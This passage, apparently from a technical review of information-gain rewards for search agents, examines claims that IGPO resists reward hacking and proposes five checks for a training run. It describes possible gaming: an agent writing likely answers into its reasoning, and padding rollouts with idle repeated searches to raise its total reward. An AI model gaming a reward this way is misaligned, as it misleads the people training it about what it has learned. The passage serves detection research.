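Reward hacking means that an agent increases its reward without getting better at the task. Wang and colleagues write that their reward "is not subject to reward hacking", because training on information gain alone did not collapse and did about as well as GRPO or better. It scored about 4 points higher than GRPO at 7B and 6 points higher at 3B on the multi-hop sets, but about 2 points lower at both sizes on the other three sets.

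An agent that had learned to collect reward without finding useful evidence would probably not have improved on multi-hop questions, so these results probably rule out severe gaming under the tested conditions. Milder gaming is still possible. For example, the agent could earn reward by writing likely answers into its reasoning, which need not lower F1 because a correct guess still counts as correct. Longer training could also produce other behaviour, and a different scorer could have other weaknesses.

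Wang and colleagues also tested whether IGPO encourages correct answers with faulty reasoning. They took the test questions that both the IGPO and GRPO agents had answered perfectly, removed the final answers and kept the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro then tried to infer each answer from that reasoning alone, with instructions to reply "unknown" if it couldn't. For the 7B agents, it was right 92.0 per cent of the time with IGPO's reasoning and 89.0 per cent with GRPO's. For the 3B agents, the figures were 94.6 and 91.2 per cent. The largest difference for the 7B agents was on MuSiQue, at 83.0 and 76.1 per cent, and there was no difference on PopQA.

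When both agents are right, IGPO's reasoning more often makes the answer clear. This might be because it lays out the evidence better, but an agent that wrote its guess into its reasoning would also do well on this test, and the reward might encourage that. To tell these apart, the test would have to check the reasoning against the retrieved documents. It also leaves out every question that either agent got wrong, where misleading rewards are most likely to have done damage.

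As further evidence, Wang and colleagues point out that IGPO's relative improvement over GRPO was larger outside the training domain than within it. They expect the opposite from an agent that relied on accidental patterns in its training data. But the relative improvement was larger partly because GRPO scored lower outside the domain. In absolute terms, the gains were slightly larger within the domain, at 8.6 points compared with 7.9 for the 7B model and 16.7 compared with 16.5 for the 3B model. IGPO's improvement does carry over to new question sets, which is good evidence that the agents learned something useful but weak evidence that the reward can't be gamed.

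### Five checks for a training run

The table lists five checks. "Published" means researchers have reported the measurement for an information-gain reward, and "related" means they have used a similar check for another reward or purpose. The remaining check is a proposal, and so are the detailed procedures and expected results below.

| Check | Expected result | Warning sign | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
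| Mean reward by turn position | Differences that make sense when one reads the rollouts | Necessary early searches average zero or less | Published |
| Reward for deliberately idle turns | Gain near zero, and no increase in the rollout's total | Adding idle turns increases the total | Related |
| Comparison with success rates of continuations | Turns that raise the success rate usually earn more | Turns that raise the success rate earn almost nothing | Related |
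| Deletion of an early turn | Later gains shrink if the turn was necessary | A turn with almost no reward proves necessary | Proposal |
| Final potential of wrong-answer rollouts | Usually lower than in correct rollouts for the same question | It keeps rising while accuracy stays flat | Published as total gain |

The designer should plot the mean raw gain and the mean final advantage at each turn position, because normalisation and later rewards can change the order of the turns. Questions with different numbers of steps need separate plots. Chen and colleagues found that the first search tended to earn the most. But in the three rollouts that Wang and colleagues print, the first search lost 0.39, 0.80 and 0.81. Although these are selected examples, they show why the designer should also read some of the searches. A sensible first search can lower the potential if it brings up names or dates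 that compete with the gold answer.

A low average reward for first searches is a problem if the final advantage is also low for searches the agent needs. Otherwise it may be harmless, because later gains can give a bridge step enough credit.

**Idle turns.** The designer can copy a finished rollout, insert a turn that repeats the previous search and its results, and run the copy through the complete reward program. The repeated turn's raw gain should be close to zero, and the rollout's total reward should not rise. If the total does rise, the agent can earn more reward by wasting turns. With IGPO, the test must include the group normalisation, because subtracting a negative mean gain adds a bonus to every extra search.

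Tao and colleagues note that redundant turns can't increase the total of TRACE's basic turn rewards. This no longer holds once the look-ahead is added. In the film-director example, the repeated search raises the sum of the look-ahead credits from 3.66 to 4.32, before the outcome term. The short test therefore has to use the credits applied in training, not just the raw gains.

Kong and colleagues ran a related check on InfoPO, which rewards an agent when a user's reply changes its next action. They were concerned that the agent might ask broad questions just to get long replies. Adjusting for length, they compared the rewards for questions that ask for a specific missing detail, such as an order number, with those for general questions such as "Could you tell me more?" A similar check for a search agent would compare precise queries with vague ones that return the same amount of text.

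A small sample of continuations can show whether the reward misses useful early steps. The designer could choose 100 early turns with gains close to zero, from both correct and incorrect rollouts, and run eight continuations from just before each turn and eight from just after it. That takes 1,600 partial rollouts, about the number of rollouts in three IGPO training batches.

Averaging over 100 turns like the bridge step in the film-director example cuts the standard error from about 0.23 to about 0.02. If the average success rate rises by 0.1 over these turns, the potential does not capture real progress. The designer can then check whether the return-to-go makes up for this. Fu and colleagues used a similar comparison to choose a judge of progress along known solutions.

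**Deleting an early turn.** This check shows whether later gains depend on an earlier turn. The designer removes the turn and everything after it, then runs the agent several times from that point. The designer also runs the agent several times with the turn in place. In both cases, the agent has as many searches left as it had after the original turn.

Suppose again that the agent in the film-director example finds the year 80 per cent of the time with the director's name and 50 per cent of the time without it. The bridge step itself earns only 0.1, but removing it lowers the average later gain from 3.68 to 2.35. Removing the repeated search should make almost no difference.

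Deleting the turn from the finished transcript and rescoring the rest isn't enough, because the later query still contains the director's name and the page it found still contains the year. The potential might therefore stay high, even though the agent could not have written that query without the deleted turn.

The check should compare the final potential of correct and incorrect rollouts of the same question, to rule out differences in difficulty. *CIGPO* pooled different questions when it compared total gains, and Wang and colleagues' plot of the policy's uncertainty about the gold answer doesn't separate correct rollouts from incorrect ones.

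When the final potential is high but the answer is wrong, the agent may have found the evidence and misread it, written down the gold answer as a guess and later rejected it, or broken the answer format. Scoring the transcript again without the agent's reasoning helps separate these cases. If the potential falls sharply, much of it came from the agent's own words rather than the documents.

An agent can search well and still end with a low potential. In Wang and colleagues' *College Lovers* rollout, the two searches had gains of −0.80 and +0.42, so the potential ended 0.38 below its starting value even though the agent had found the evidence it needed.
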